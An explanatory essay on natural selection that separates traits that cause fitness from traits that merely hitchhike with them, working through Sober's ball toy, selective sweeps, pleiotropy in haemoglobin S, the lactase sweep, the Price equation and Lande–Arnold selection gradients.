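# Selection of and selection for: traits that cause fitness and traits that hitchhike

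## What is the difference between selection of a trait and selection for it?

Natural selection is the process by which a population changes because some of its members survive and reproduce better than others. When a biologist says that selection made a trait common, this can mean that organisms with the trait did better than organisms without it, or that they did better because of it. In his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, the philosopher Elliott Sober called the first selection *of* a trait and the second selection *for* a trait. A heart, for example, pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. If animals with hearts once outlived animals without them, there was selection of both pumping and thumping, because the same animals did both, but there was selection for pumping alone, because only pumping helped them survive.

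A trait is any feature in which organisms can differ, such as leg length, colour or behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reviews the biologist Richard Lewontin's much-copied list of what evolution by selection requires: traits vary, the variation is heritable (offspring tend to resemble their parents), and different variants survive and reproduce at different rates. Darwin's example was a long-legged wolf, which catches more prey, starves less often and leaves long-legged pups.

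Fitness is an organism's propensity to survive and reproduce in its surroundings. An organism's actual number of offspring can differ from what its fitness would lead us to expect, just as a fair coin can land heads seven times in ten. Biologists mostly care about the fitness of traits, which the chapter *Fitness* in Sober's textbook *Philosophy of Biology* defines as the average fitness of the organisms that have the trait. So two traits that occur in exactly the same organisms must have the same fitness, whatever effects each one has.

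### Sober's toy

Sober explained the distinction with a child's toy, a closed cylinder containing balls of three sizes and a stack of discs with gaps between them. Each disc has holes, large ones in the top disc and smaller ones in each disc below. In the version described in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010), the largest balls are red, the middle-sized ones yellow and the smallest green. If the cylinder is turned upside down and shaken, the balls all collect at one end. When it is set upright and shaken again, they settle with red on top, yellow in the middle and green at the bottom.

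Reaching the bottom stands for survival. The small balls survive, and so do the green ones. But a ball gets through a hole because it is narrower than the hole, and its colour makes no difference. So there was selection of small balls and of green balls, but selection for smallness only.

We stipulate that the balls that reach the bottom win. We could instead say that the aim is to stay on top, and then there would be selection for being large. Either way, the toy sorts by size. In nature this choice does not arise, because surviving and reproducing is what counts. Whether a ball falls through depends on its size relative to the hole, just as a wolf's speed matters relative to the speed of the deer.

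The toy also makes selection look like a filter. Luque (2016) objects in *From Toys to Games* that selection can go on without anything being held back. Luque imagines ten healthy birds arriving on an island with plenty of food. One pair digests food twice as fast as the rest and so has more time to breed. Every bird leaves offspring, but the fast digesters still make up a growing share of the flock. Luque also built a computer game in which each blue ball makes two copies of itself per generation and each red ball makes one. Starting from one of each, there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones by the sixth generation, and no ball has died. The objection to the sieve picture is fair, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between selection of and selection for, since one can still ask which feature made the successful birds breed faster and which features they merely shared.

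### The two definitions

Sober (2008) defines both terms in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*. There is selection for a trait T in a population when having T causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and having the alternatives present in that population causes them to do worse. There is selection of T when individuals with T have a higher average fitness than individuals without it.

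Only the first definition contains the word "causes." To establish selection of green balls, one need only compare how well they do on average with how well the others do. That comparison doesn't show why the averages differ, so to establish selection for greenness one would have to show that being green causes balls to reach the bottom.

Selection for a trait is always selection for it over an alternative that was present at the time. If the toy contains only small balls, each one still falls through because it is small, but there is no selection for smallness because there are no larger balls for the small ones to do better than.

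The 1984 book, as quoted in Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, defines selection of a trait slightly differently: a kind of object was selected if the process increased that kind's representation. This definition is based on the outcome, while the later one is based on relative fitness. The two agree for the toy. The later definition is safer for populations in which chance also affects the outcome, because a fitter trait can fail to spread by chance.

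The definitions also differ in whether one trait's name can replace another's. In the toy, the green balls are the small balls, so whatever is true of the average green ball is true of the average small ball. A true statement about selection of a trait therefore stays true when "small" replaces "green". A statement about selection for a trait identifies the property that made the difference, and two properties of the same ball can have different effects. Replacing "small" with "green" in a true statement of this kind can make it false. Philosophers call statements of the first kind transparent and statements of the second kind opaque.

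The opacity here applies to the property, so redescribing the object that has it doesn't change whether the statement is true. If the ball nearest the window fell because it was small, and a child dropped that same ball yesterday, then the ball the child dropped yesterday fell because it was small. Sober makes this point in a footnote, and it answers the natural suspicion that opaque statements must be about how people describe things rather than about the things themselves. The causal facts are about the balls and the holes, and specifically about particular properties of the balls.

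### Testing for the cause

Someone who could not see the holes could still find out that size determines which balls reach the bottom, by considering balls that the toy does not contain. A small ball that was not green would have reached the bottom, but a green ball that was not small would not have. Anyone can carry out this test by painting some of the balls. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga 2011) sets out the test in this counterfactual form.

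Biologists do much the same with organisms. Sober suggests muffling the sound of a heart while letting it pump, and then stopping the pumping while keeping the sound. When two genes always occur together in the wild, researchers can disable one, then the other, then both in the laboratory, and see which loss reduces the animal's number of offspring. Kettlewell studied dark and light peppered moths in polluted and unpolluted woods. He tried to measure whether dark moths died at a different rate from light ones, which is a question about selection of. He also put moths on matching and non-matching trees to see whether predators took the conspicuous ones, which is a question about selection for. According to *Fitness*, he found that moths that match their tree are harder to see.

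The test gives evidence of the causal fact but does not define it. According to Artiga, the statements about imaginary balls are true because size is causally relevant, and running through those statements is a method for finding the relevant property. Similarly, a thermometer is a good way to find out how hot something is, but a faulty reading does not change the temperature.

One practical reason to keep the test apart from the definition is that the test can give the wrong answer. Suppose someone adds a light sensor to the toy that opens a hatch for any green ball that gets stuck. A small green ball drops through the holes as usual, and the hatch never opens. The ball reached the bottom because it was small. But it would also have reached the bottom if it had been large, through the hatch, so by the simple test size would wrongly appear to have made no difference. Sober mentions this kind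 of problem, which philosophers call overdetermination, along with causes that only raise the chance of their effects. He concludes that anyone who wants to derive "what if" statements from causal claims has to word them carefully. In other cases the test can't be applied at all. Every green ball is coloured, so nobody can compare a green ball with a green but colourless one, and the test can't be used to distinguish selection for being green from selection for having a colour.

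### When the correlation is imperfect

In Sober's toy, colour and size are perfectly correlated. Traits in living populations rarely are. Suppose there are 100 balls, 50 small and 50 large, and a disc that only small balls can pass through.

| | Green | Not green | How many pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 45 | 5 | all 50 |
| Large | 5 | 45 | none |
| Share that passes | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Green balls pass nine times as often as the others, going from half of the balls at the start to 45 of the 50 at the bottom. By Sober's definition, there is strong selection of green balls. But colour makes no difference once size is held fixed, because every small ball passes and no large ball does.

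The whole gap of 80 percentage points arises because 90% of green balls are small, compared with only 10% of the other balls. If the balls were repainted so that half of each size were green, green balls would pass at 50%, the same rate as the rest, while all the small balls and none of the large ones would still pass.

The ten odd balls, five small ones that are not green and five large ones that are, provide comparisons that previously required painting. When a correlation is imperfect, the population already contains some of the comparisons that an experimenter would otherwise have to make. If the correlation were perfect, those ten balls would be missing, and watching the toy from outside could not separate the effects of colour and size. The rows rule out colour in this toy, but they don't rule out weight, because the small balls may also be lighter and the table doesn't record weight.

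This kind of correlation can spread a harmful trait as well as one that has no effect on fitness. *Fitness* gives an example of zebras that are either fast or slow and either resistant or vulnerable to a disease. Fast and resistant zebras have a fitness of 4, fast and vulnerable ones 3, slow and resistant ones 2, and slow and vulnerable ones 1. Resistance therefore adds one point to a zebra's fitness, whether it is fast or slow. But if every fast zebra is vulnerable and every slow one is resistant, the vulnerable zebras average 3 and the resistant ones 2. Vulnerability then spreads because the vulnerable zebras are fast, even though it lowers their fitness.

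This can happen even if the correlation is incomplete. If a fraction *v* of the vulnerable zebras and a fraction *r* of the resistant ones are fast, their averages are 1 + 2*v* and 2 + 2*r*. The vulnerable zebras have the higher average whenever *v* exceeds *r* by more than one half. If speed and resistance are independent, *v* equals *r* and the resistant zebras have the higher average by one point, the amount that resistance adds.

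There can be selection of a trait without selection for it, and even with selection against it. There can also be selection for a trait without selection of it, as in a case from Sober's 1984 book that Jeler discusses. Type A resists predators better, type B resists disease better, and the two advantages cancel exactly. The two types have the same average fitness, so there is no selection of either. But predators and disease both kill selectively, so there is selection for both kinds of resistance.

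A laboratory study found something close to this. Candolin (2004), whose results Jeler reports, studied male water boatmen, insects that compete for females and have a broad clawlike segment on each front leg. A large body helped a male to mate, but a large claw segment hindered him. Since large males tended to have large claw segments, the two effects offset each other, and males with claw segments of very different sizes had about equal mating success. A comparison of averages would have suggested that claw size did not matter.

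### Chance spread

A trait can also become common without selection of either kind, through what biologists call drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* models this with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a handful while blindfolded, and the handful becomes the next generation. If the urn holds 50 green and 50 red balls, a draw of ten will split at least eight to two, in favour of either colour, about once in eleven tries. A draw of fifty will practically never split as unevenly as forty to ten. Small populations therefore drift faster than large ones, and over enough generations one colour can replace the other.

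If green gains in such a draw, more green balls than red have "survived", but there was no selection of green. Fitness depends on chances, and every ball in the urn had the same chance, so the averages compared in the definition are equal however the draw turns out.

Colour has no effect on which balls are drawn from the urn or which get through the toy, but in the toy it is tied to another difference that does. The green balls will therefore get through again if the 100 balls are shaken again, whereas red is as likely as green to become more common in another draw from the urn. The philosopher Roberta Millstein, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, defines drift as a process in which no heritable difference is causally relevant to reproductive success, and selection as one in which some such difference is. On this view, selection and drift are different processes,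 and the result can be a misleading guide to which one occurred. If small balls happen to jam in their holes one day, that is still selection for smallness, with an unlikely outcome. In practice the two mix, because every real population is finite and chance always affects selection in it.

### What the spread of a trait explains

A biologist who knows which types are fitter, and that their traits are heritable, can say which types will probably be more common next year. Sober grants that models built only on "selection of" already explain a good deal about how traits are distributed. Their predictions go wrong when the correlations between traits change. Green balls will keep reaching the bottom as long as most of them are small, but someone who knows only that green balls do well can't tell when that will stop.

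The larger difference is in what we can infer from a trait being common. Spraying has made many farm pests resistant to DDT, and the resistance spread because it helped insects survive the spraying. Suppose that the insects in one field also became paler over the same years, and that the pale ones were the resistant ones. There was then selection of both traits, but being pale may give no advantage in a sprayed field. Pale insects became common because resistance kept insects alive and paleness came with it, most likely through one of the genetic ties that let a trait spread without helping its bearers. If resistance were bred into dark insects and the field were sprayed again, the pale ones would lose their lead.

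## How can a trait spread without helping its bearers?

If paleness spread along with DDT resistance, something must have kept the two traits together from one generation to the next. The two main candidates are linkage and pleiotropy. In linkage, the traits depend on separate pieces of DNA that lie so close together that parents usually pass them on as a unit. In pleiotropy, one piece of DNA affects both colour and resistance. Either can make insects paler even if paleness doesn't help them, but only with linkage can later generations easily inherit one trait without the other.

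### Genes, chromosomes and recombination

DNA stores hereditary information in the order of four chemical units called bases. A chromosome is a single DNA molecule with its packaging, and a human chromosome is roughly 50 to 250 million bases long. A gene is a stretch of a chromosome that cells use to make a particular product, usually a protein. Mutations, which are mostly copying errors, create different versions of a gene, called alleles or variants. Geneticists also use these terms for differences outside genes.

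Most animals and plants carry their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent, and put one of each pair into every egg or sperm. That chromosome is usually a mix of the two, because the members of a pair first line up and swap matching stretches, a process called recombination. Suppose one chromosome carries a variant for paleness and another for resistance, and its partner carries neither. An egg receives both variants or neither unless a swap separates them, in which case it can receive just one.

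The recombination rate, *r*, is the share of eggs or sperm in which two sites have been separated in this way. It increases with the distance between the sites. LibreTexts' *The Effects of Linked Selection*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives a typical rate of one in 100 million per base per generation, so sites 100,000 bases apart have an *r* of about 0.001. For sites on different chromosomes, *r* is 0.5.

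Linkage disequilibrium concerns how often variants occur together in a population, whereas linkage concerns only where they sit. If 30% of chromosomes carry one variant and 10% carry another, we would expect 3% to carry both by chance. If 8% do, the two are in linkage disequilibrium. This is the genetic counterpart of the correlation between green and small in Sober's toy. Without selection or other disturbances, recombination removes a fraction *r* of the disequilibrium in each generation. Half is gone after about 69 generations when *r* is 0.01, and after about 690 when *r* is 0.001.

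### A selective sweep, step by step

The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith and the mathematician John Haigh gave the standard account of how a neutral variant can spread because it is near a helpful one. Their 1974 paper, *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, examined what happens around a helpful mutation as it takes over a population. Biologists now call such a takeover a selective sweep.

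The mutation arises on a single chromosome, one of 2*N* copies of that chromosome in a population of *N* individuals with paired chromosomes. That copy already carries particular variants at nearby sites. These variants did not help produce the mutation, and we can suppose that they do not affect survival or reproduction.

Most new helpful mutations disappear by chance, because the first carrier's few offspring may not inherit the mutation or may die for unrelated reasons. In Maynard Smith and Haigh's simulations, a mutation with a 10% advantage died out 352 times and took over 72 times.

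A mutation that survives this stage becomes common quickly. If its selective advantage is *s*, a chromosome with the mutation leaves an average of 1 + *s* copies in the next generation for every copy that an ordinary chromosome leaves. With *s* = 0.05 and 2*N* = 20,000, the sweep takes around 400 generations. At first, almost every new copy of the mutation comes with its original neighbours, so those neighbours become common too.

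Recombination limits this hitchhiking. When an individual has one chromosome with the mutation and one without, the two can swap segments, which can put the mutation alongside different variants. The further a site lies from the mutation, the more often this happens during the sweep. By the end, every chromosome has the mutation and nearly all have the same variants right beside it, but more distant sites keep the old mixture of variants.

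The chapter illustrates this with HIV from a patient taking the drug efavirenz. Within 161 days, a resistance mutation arose and spread, and one dominant type replaced a varied collection of viral sequences, even in stretches unrelated to resistance.

### How many copies keep the original neighbour?

A short calculation gives the approximate share. Let *p* be the fraction of chromosomes that carry the helpful mutation. It grows slowly while the mutation is rare, fastest when half the chromosomes have it, and slowly again when few others remain to be replaced:

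d*p*/d*t* = *s p* (1 − *p*)

Now pick a chromosome at the end of the sweep and trace the site next to the mutation back through its ancestors. In each generation there is a chance *r* that the site came from the other chromosome of the pair. If that chromosome also had the mutation, nothing changes, because both descend from the same founder. The swap matters only if the other chromosome lacked the mutation, which has probability 1 − *p*. The expected number of swaps that matter is therefore the sum of *r*(1 − *p*) over the whole sweep. Replacing d*t* by d*p* / [*s p* (1 − *p*)] cancels the factor 1 − *p*:

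∫ *r* (1 − *p*) d*t* = (*r*/*s*) ∫ d*p*/*p* = (*r*/*s*) ln(2*N*)

The last integral runs from *p* = 1/(2*N*), a single copy, to *p* = 1. When rare events happen at random and we expect *x* of them, the chance that none happens is e^(−*x*). So

share that keeps the original neighbour ≈ e^(−(*r*/*s*) ln(2*N*)) = (2*N*)^(−*r*/*s*)

Suppose a neutral variant is present on 10% of chromosomes, and the helpful mutation arises beside a copy of it. With 2*N* = 20,000, *s* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.001, the exponent is −0.02 and 82% of the final chromosomes keep that copy. Recombination replaced it on the other 18% with a copy from the rest of the population, where 10% of chromosomes had the same variant, which adds 1.8 percentage points. The variant's frequency therefore rises from 10% to about 84%. The table repeats this calculation for other distances, at the typical recombination rate.

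| Distance in bases | *r* | Keep the original neighbour | Final frequency of the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 98% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 82% | 84% |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 14% | 22% |
| 5 million | 0.05 | under 0.01% | 10% |

Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, notes that the ratio of *r* to *s* must be well below 1 for a sweep to have much effect. In the last row the ratio is 1, and the variant ends at its starting frequency.

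The variant spread here because the mutation happened to arise next to it. The mutation had a nine in ten chance of arising on a chromosome without the variant, in which case the variant would have fallen from 10% to 1.8% at *r* = 0.001. The variant's average frequency over both cases is exactly 10%, so a neutral variant gains nothing, on average, from a helpful mutation arising nearby. But once the mutation has arisen beside the variant, the variant's rise is no longer due to random sampling, because chromosomes that carry it have higher average fitness while the sweep lasts. There is therefore selection of the variant, but not selection for it.

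Schweinsberg and Durrett, in *Random partitions approximating the coalescence of lineages during a selective sweep*, proved that this approximation becomes accurate as the population grows, but only slowly. In their 10,000 simulations with 2*N* = 20,000 and *s* = 0.1, 8.2% of copies lost the original neighbour at a distance where the formula predicts 10%, and 33.7% did where it predicts 40%. In real sweeps, therefore, somewhat more copies keep their original neighbour than the formula predicts. Maynard Smith and Haigh had recognised that a mutation that escapes early loss must have spread unusually fast at the start, which leaves less time for recombination, but they thought the resulting error was probably very small.

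Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2006), in *An approximate sampling formula under genetic hitchhiking*, use 2*Ns* in place of 2*N* in the logarithm. This predicts losses of 7.7% and 32% in the two simulated cases, much closer to the simulation results. In the worked example, it raises the predicted final frequencies from 84% to 88% and from 22% to 33%. The simple formula is good enough to show which neighbours travel with a mutation, but I would not trust its second digit.

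### The lactase sweep

Most people's guts stop making much lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after early childhood. Many people of European descent keep making it because of a one-base change in DNA that regulates the lactase gene. *Genetic signatures of strong recent positive selection at the lactase gene* (2004) examined 101 variable sites over 3.2 million bases around this gene. In populations of northern European descent, about 77% of chromosomes carried the same combination of variants, which extended largely unbroken for more than a million bases.

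The length matters because recombination gradually moves a variant onto many different genetic backgrounds. Carriers of a variant that drifted slowly to high frequency should therefore share only a short stretch of DNA around it. A common variant that still sits in a long unbroken block probably became common quickly. The 2004 study put the period of strong selection within the past 5,000 to 10,000 years.

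Ancient DNA has since shown the rise more directly. *The lactase persistence allele* (2019) collected data on 1,917 ancient people from western Eurasia, of whom 774 had usable DNA at this site. Only a couple of sightings of the variant date from before 5,000 years ago, and those may be errors. By 2,500 years ago it occurred from Ireland to Central Asia but was still rare. In Britain it had levelled off near its present frequency by around 1,500 years ago.

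Besides the change that keeps lactase switched on, the block contains eight protein-coding genes, according to *PopHumanScan*, a catalogue of regions of the human genome that show signs of selection. From European data alone, any of the variants that travelled together could have been the one selection favoured. The best evidence for the lactase change comes from other populations. *World-wide distributions of lactase persistence alleles and the complex effects of recombination* describes at least five separate mutations in the same regulatory stretch, some of them found in the Middle East and Africa. These mutations arose independently and all keep lactase production going, so it would be an odd coincidence if each had become common because of some other beneficial variant nearby.

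That doesn't explain why it helped. The 2019 analysis mentions extra calories, hygiene, and vitamin D or calcium as possible explanations, but describes none of them as fully convincing. Biologists can have good evidence that selection favoured a gene's effect without knowing what advantage the effect brought.

The lactase sweep is also simpler than most. It is a hard sweep, meaning that the favoured variant spread on one genetic background. *Soft selective sweeps* explains that in a soft sweep, several backgrounds carry the favoured variant at the end, either because the mutation arose more than once or because it was already common when it became useful. No single set of neighbouring variants then takes over. Hard sweeps all the way to 100% have been rare in human history. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*,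 nevertheless found 479 places in the genome where a variant had steadily risen or fallen in frequency over roughly the past ten thousand years. They caution that the variant they track may be a marker for the one that selection acted on, which may even lie in a neighbouring gene.

### Harmful passengers and background selection

A hitchhiking variant can even be harmful. If a mutation raises fitness by 5% and the variant beside it reduces fitness by 1%, chromosomes with both still have an advantage of about 4% over chromosomes with neither. The harmful variant spreads for the same reason that vulnerability spread among the fast zebras. Recombination can separate the two, producing a chromosome with the helpful mutation but not the harmful variant. That chromosome has the full 5% advantage, so it tends to outcompete chromosomes with both.

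The outcome depends on whether a clean combination appears and survives during the sweep. If one does, the harmful variant never reaches 100%. Once everybody has the helpful mutation, the harmful variant no longer comes with any advantage, and selection can remove it. If no clean combination gets established, the population loses the alternative to the harmful variant and must wait for a new mutation or an immigrant to bring it back. Maynard Smith and Haigh calculated the chance of this loss for variants that selection would otherwise keep in the population. It is appreciable only when *r* is not much larger than 1/*N*, which in a large population means sites extremely close to the mutation.

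Simulations in *Evidence for Hitchhiking of Deleterious Mutations within the Human Genome* showed that a sweep reduced the total number of harmful variants nearby, because it eliminated most of the genetic backgrounds that carried them. But at intermediate recombination rates, it increased the number of harmful variants that were very common.

Mining began at one copper mine in the 1860s, and monkeyflowers that tolerated copper took over the contaminated ground. *Indirect Evolution of Hybrid Lethality Due to Linkage with Selected Locus* traces a variant that kills certain hybrid offspring to a site closely linked to the one under selection. Researchers have not found the lethal variant in neighbouring populations away from the mine. In the study's model, a variant could reach high frequency within the 150 or so generations available if its recombination rate with the selected site (*r*) was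 no more than about 0.005. The lethal variant could therefore have spread without helping the plants cope with copper.

The evidence of harm is weaker for the lactase block. *Association of the Lactase Persistence Haplotype Block With Disease Risk* cites earlier work that found several protein-changing variants in the region, some predicted to be harmful or neutral, but it was unclear whether any of them damages health.

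Background selection also affects neutral variants through their neighbours, but it needs no helpful mutation. Harmful mutations arise constantly, and when selection removes the chromosomes that carry them, it also removes the neutral variants on those chromosomes. Suppose 2% of chromosomes carry a harmful mutation at some site at any given time, and a neutral site is so close that recombination almost never separates the two. Only the other 98% can leave copies in the distant future, so diversity at the neutral site falls by about 2%. If harmful mutations occur at many sites in the region, the losses add up. Unlike a sweep, which quickly makes one background common, background selection steadily removes many backgrounds.

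Selective sweeps and background selection both leave less diversity where recombination is rare, so they are hard to tell apart. Biologists first attributed this pattern in fruit flies to sweeps. In 2008 Charlesworth, who helped develop the theory of background selection, pointed out that nobody had ruled out background selection as a major cause. LibreTexts fits both models to the same fruit-fly data and gets very similar curves. More detailed work cited there finds that diversity dips further around changes that altered a protein than around changes that did not. Background selection explains most of the shallower dips, but explaining the deeper ones also requires sweeps. So low variation in a stretch of DNA is not, on its own, good evidence that anything in it was selected for.

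### Pleiotropy

Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. In haemoglobin S, a variant, a change of one base in a gene alters one of the protein's building blocks. People who inherit one copy of the variant have considerable protection against severe malaria. People who inherit two copies have sickle-cell disease, in which red cells become stiff and misshapen and block small blood vessels. The same change also alters the protein's electric charge, so it moves through a laboratory gel at a different speed.

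The variant became common in malarial regions because one copy protects, and sickle-cell disease came with it. How common it gets depends on the balance of costs. Let *q* be the frequency of S, let malaria reduce the fitness of people with no copy by a fraction *m*, and let the disease reduce the fitness of people with two copies by a fraction *d*. An ordinary allele pays the cost *m* when it is paired with another ordinary one, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. An S allele pays *d* when it is paired with another S, with probability *q*. The two do equally well when (1 − *q*)*m* = *qd*, which gives

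*q* = *m* / (*m* + *d*)

If malaria reduces the fitness of people without the allele by 10%, and the genetic disease is always fatal before adulthood, *q* settles at one in eleven. About 17% of newborns then carry one copy, and about one in 120 has the disease. These inputs are only illustrative, but the result shows how a lethal condition can remain common for thousands of years. At this equilibrium there is no longer selection of either allele, but there is still selection for malaria resistance and against the disease.

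Haemoglobin S has linked passengers as well. Charlesworth lists among the early signs of a sweep in human DNA the finding that people with S also tended to have particular harmless variants near the gene. A swap between S and one of these variants can separate them, but no swap can separate S from its own effects, because they come from the same site. For those effects, *r* = 0 in the sweep formula. Any number to the power of zero is 1, so every copy of S keeps them, both during the sweep and in all later generations.

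A pleiotropic effect can still be lost, though not through recombination. Selection may favour a different mutation that brings the benefit without the cost, or another gene may reduce the harm. For instance, some people with two copies of S keep making the fetal form of haemoglobin as adults, and their disease is usually milder. The effect can also become rarer when conditions change. Where malaria disappears, S loses its advantage and declines, and so does the disease.

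It is often unclear whether one variant causes both traits or two nearby variants are inherited together. Akbari and colleagues found that a variant in the immune gene *HLA-DQB1* rose from about 0% to 20% over the past 4,000 years, with an estimated advantage of 4.4%. People with two copies are about 19 times as susceptible to coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. Coeliac disease is unlikely to explain the rise, and the variant probably spread because of protection against some infection. That protection could come from the same variant or from another one nearby, since immune genes are packed closely together in this region. A large enough sample might reveal chromosomes that carry the protection without the added risk of coeliac disease, which should exist if the protection comes from a nearby variant but not if one variant has both effects.

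If the insects' paleness is only linked to resistance, crossing resistant pale insects with vulnerable dark ones, and then breeding from the offspring, will sooner or later produce some that are dark and resistant. If one variant causes both traits, every insect that gets its resistance from that variant will also inherit its effect on colour, and a dark resistant insect will need a different mutation for one of the two traits.

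## How can statistics separate a cause of fitness from its correlates?

Crossing insects in the laboratory can show whether paleness and resistance can be inherited separately. In the field, biologists often have only measurements and a record of which animals survived, and after spraying the survivors will be both paler and more resistant. To find out which trait affected survival, they compare animals that differ in one trait but are alike in the other, usually by regression. The method builds on an equation that George Price published in 1970.

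### The Price equation

The equation splits the change in a population's average into two parts. Let *z* be an individual's value for some trait, such as its height, or 1 if it is green and 0 if it is not. Let *w* be its relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population average, so that the average of *w* is 1. Let Δ*z* be the difference between its offspring's average value and its own. Then

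Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z̄* is the average of *z*, and E is an average over all the parents. Cov is the covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when individuals with high values of one quantity tend to have high values of the other.

The derivation starts with the offspring average. A parent with twice the average fitness counts twice in that average, which is therefore E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)), or E(*wz*) + E(*w* Δ*z*). Subtracting the parents' average, E(*z*), leaves E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*). Because *w* averages 1, E(*z*) equals E(*w*)E(*z*), so the first two terms are the covariance of *w* and *z*.

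We can apply Price's equation to the 100 balls, of which 50 are small, 50 are green and 45 are both. Half the balls pass the disc, so a ball that passes has a relative fitness of 2 and a ball that fails has 0. For greenness, E(*wz*) is 45 × 2 / 100 = 0.9, and subtracting 0.5 gives a covariance of 0.4, which matches the rise in the share of green balls from 50% to 90%. The second term is zero because no ball changed colour. If five of the 45 green balls that passed had lost their paint on the way, the second term would have been −0.1 and the share would have ended at 80%. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

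For a trait that an individual either has or lacks, the covariance equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in average fitness between individuals with the trait and those without it, where *p* is the proportion with the trait. For green balls that is 0.25 × (1.8 − 0.2) = 0.4. The covariance is therefore positive exactly when individuals with the trait have higher average fitness, which is Sober's definition of selection of a trait. The two match only if *w* is expected fitness rather than a count of actual offspring.

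The same calculation gives smallness a covariance of 0.5. The arithmetic does not show that size is the cause and colour the correlate. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) lists three ways a positive covariance can arise: the trait raises fitness, fitness raises the trait, or a third factor raises both.

Even complete data don't remove this ambiguity. In *Is information a selectable trait?*, Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014) measured both terms in populations of self-copying computer programs, where they could record every individual in every generation. They found strong selection of how much information a program's code held about its environment. But they needed a separate argument to conclude that the information caused the fitness, which was that they found it hard to imagine how high fitness could add information, or how a third factor could produce both.

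The equation also covers only one step. Karev explains in *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* that the covariance at one step doesn't determine the covariance at the next, so any longer forecast needs further assumptions. Some critics have compared the equation to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison and replies that a child learning the game needs to be told exactly that.

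### From differentials to gradients

In *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, Lande and Arnold (1983) showed how to divide the covariance among several traits. They proposed measuring selection as an alternative to the practice Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had complained about four years earlier, in which biologists split organisms into separate traits and made up an adaptive story for each.

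Their method begins with the selection differential, *s*, which is a trait's average after selection minus its average before. (In the sweep formula, *s* stood for the advantage of a mutation.) The differential is the first Price term applied to a single bout of selection. It includes the trait's own effect on fitness and the effects of everything correlated with it.

The next ingredient is a table, *P*, of how much each trait varies and how strongly each pair of traits varies together. With two traits, the differentials are

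*s*₁ = *P*₁₁*β*₁ + *P*₁₂*β*₂

*s*₂ = *P*₁₂*β*₁ + *P*₂₂*β*₂

where *P*₁₁ and *P*₂₂ are the variances and *P*₁₂ is the covariance between the traits. The *β*s are the selection gradients. A trait's gradient is the change in relative fitness for each unit of that trait among individuals that are alike in the other one. So each differential has a direct part, which comes from the trait's own gradient, and an indirect part, which comes from the other trait's gradient by way of the covariance.

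The biologist knows the differentials, *s*, and *P*, and solves for the gradients, *β*. For any number of traits, the solution is *β* = *P*⁻¹*s*, where *P*⁻¹ is the inverse of *P*. This is the same calculation as a multiple regression of relative fitness on the traits. In the table of 100 balls, it amounts to comparing green balls with other balls in the same row.

Offspring inherit only some of these differences. A second table, *G*, contains the part of the variances and covariances that parents pass on through their genes. The expected change in the next generation is *Gβ*. With a single trait, this reduces to the differential times the heritability, a formula animal breeders already used.

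Suppose the insects in the sprayed field differ in paleness and in how much they make of an enzyme that breaks down DDT. We measure both in standard deviations, so both variances are 1. The correlation between them is 0.8, the same as between green and small in the 100 balls. An extra standard deviation of enzyme raises relative fitness by 0.5, and paleness has no effect on it. The differentials are

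*s*₁ = 1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.5

*s*₂ = 0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.4

Judged by its differential, paleness looks nearly as useful as the enzyme. Solving for its gradient gives

*β*₂ = (*s*₂ − 0.8*s*₁) / (1 − 0.8²) = (0.4 − 0.4) / 0.36 = 0

The same step for the enzyme gives (0.5 − 0.32) / 0.36 = 0.5. There was selection of both traits, and the regression correctly attributes all of it to the enzyme.

If *G* is half of *P*, the next generation has on average 0.25 more enzyme and is 0.20 paler. The change in paleness is a correlated response, caused by the genetic covariance between the traits. If the traits were correlated only because of how the insects grew up, *G* would have no covariance between them. The survivors would still be 0.4 paler than the population before spraying, but their offspring would be no paler than that population.

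*Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger 2017) describes how Arnold later used the response equation in reverse on Californian garter snakes. Inland snakes have about 16 more body vertebrae and 10 more tail vertebrae than coastal ones. Arnold estimated *G* from mothers and their offspring, then calculated which selection gradients would have produced those differences. Selection on the body count accounted for 91% of the difference in the body, but selection on the tail count accounted for only 51% of the difference in the tail, and the rest was a correlated response. These figures assume that *G* stayed the same while the populations diverged and that drift played no part, and both assumptions are hard to check.

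### Bugs after a storm

Lande and Arnold tried their method on stink bugs that Arnold had collected along the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. Of the 94 bugs, 39 were alive and 55 were dead. Holsinger gives the results for four body measurements, including one of the scutellum, a plate on the bug's back. Values are in standard deviations, and the figure after each ± is the standard error.

| Measurement | Selection differential | Selection gradient |
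|---|---|---|
| Head | −0.11 | −0.03 ± 0.17 |
| Thorax | −0.06 | +0.58 ± 0.19 |
| Scutellum | −0.28 | −0.17 ± 0.15 |
| Wing | −0.43 | −0.74 ± 0.18 |

The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the bugs as a whole. But among bugs with similar wings, heads and scutella, those with a large thorax were more likely to be alive. The thorax itself contributes +0.58 to its differential. Bugs with a large thorax also tend to have long wings (a correlation of 0.71), and long wings were a serious handicap, so the wings contribute 0.71 × −0.74, or −0.53. The head and scutellum together contribute another −0.12. The total is −0.07, which matches the measured −0.06 apart from rounding.

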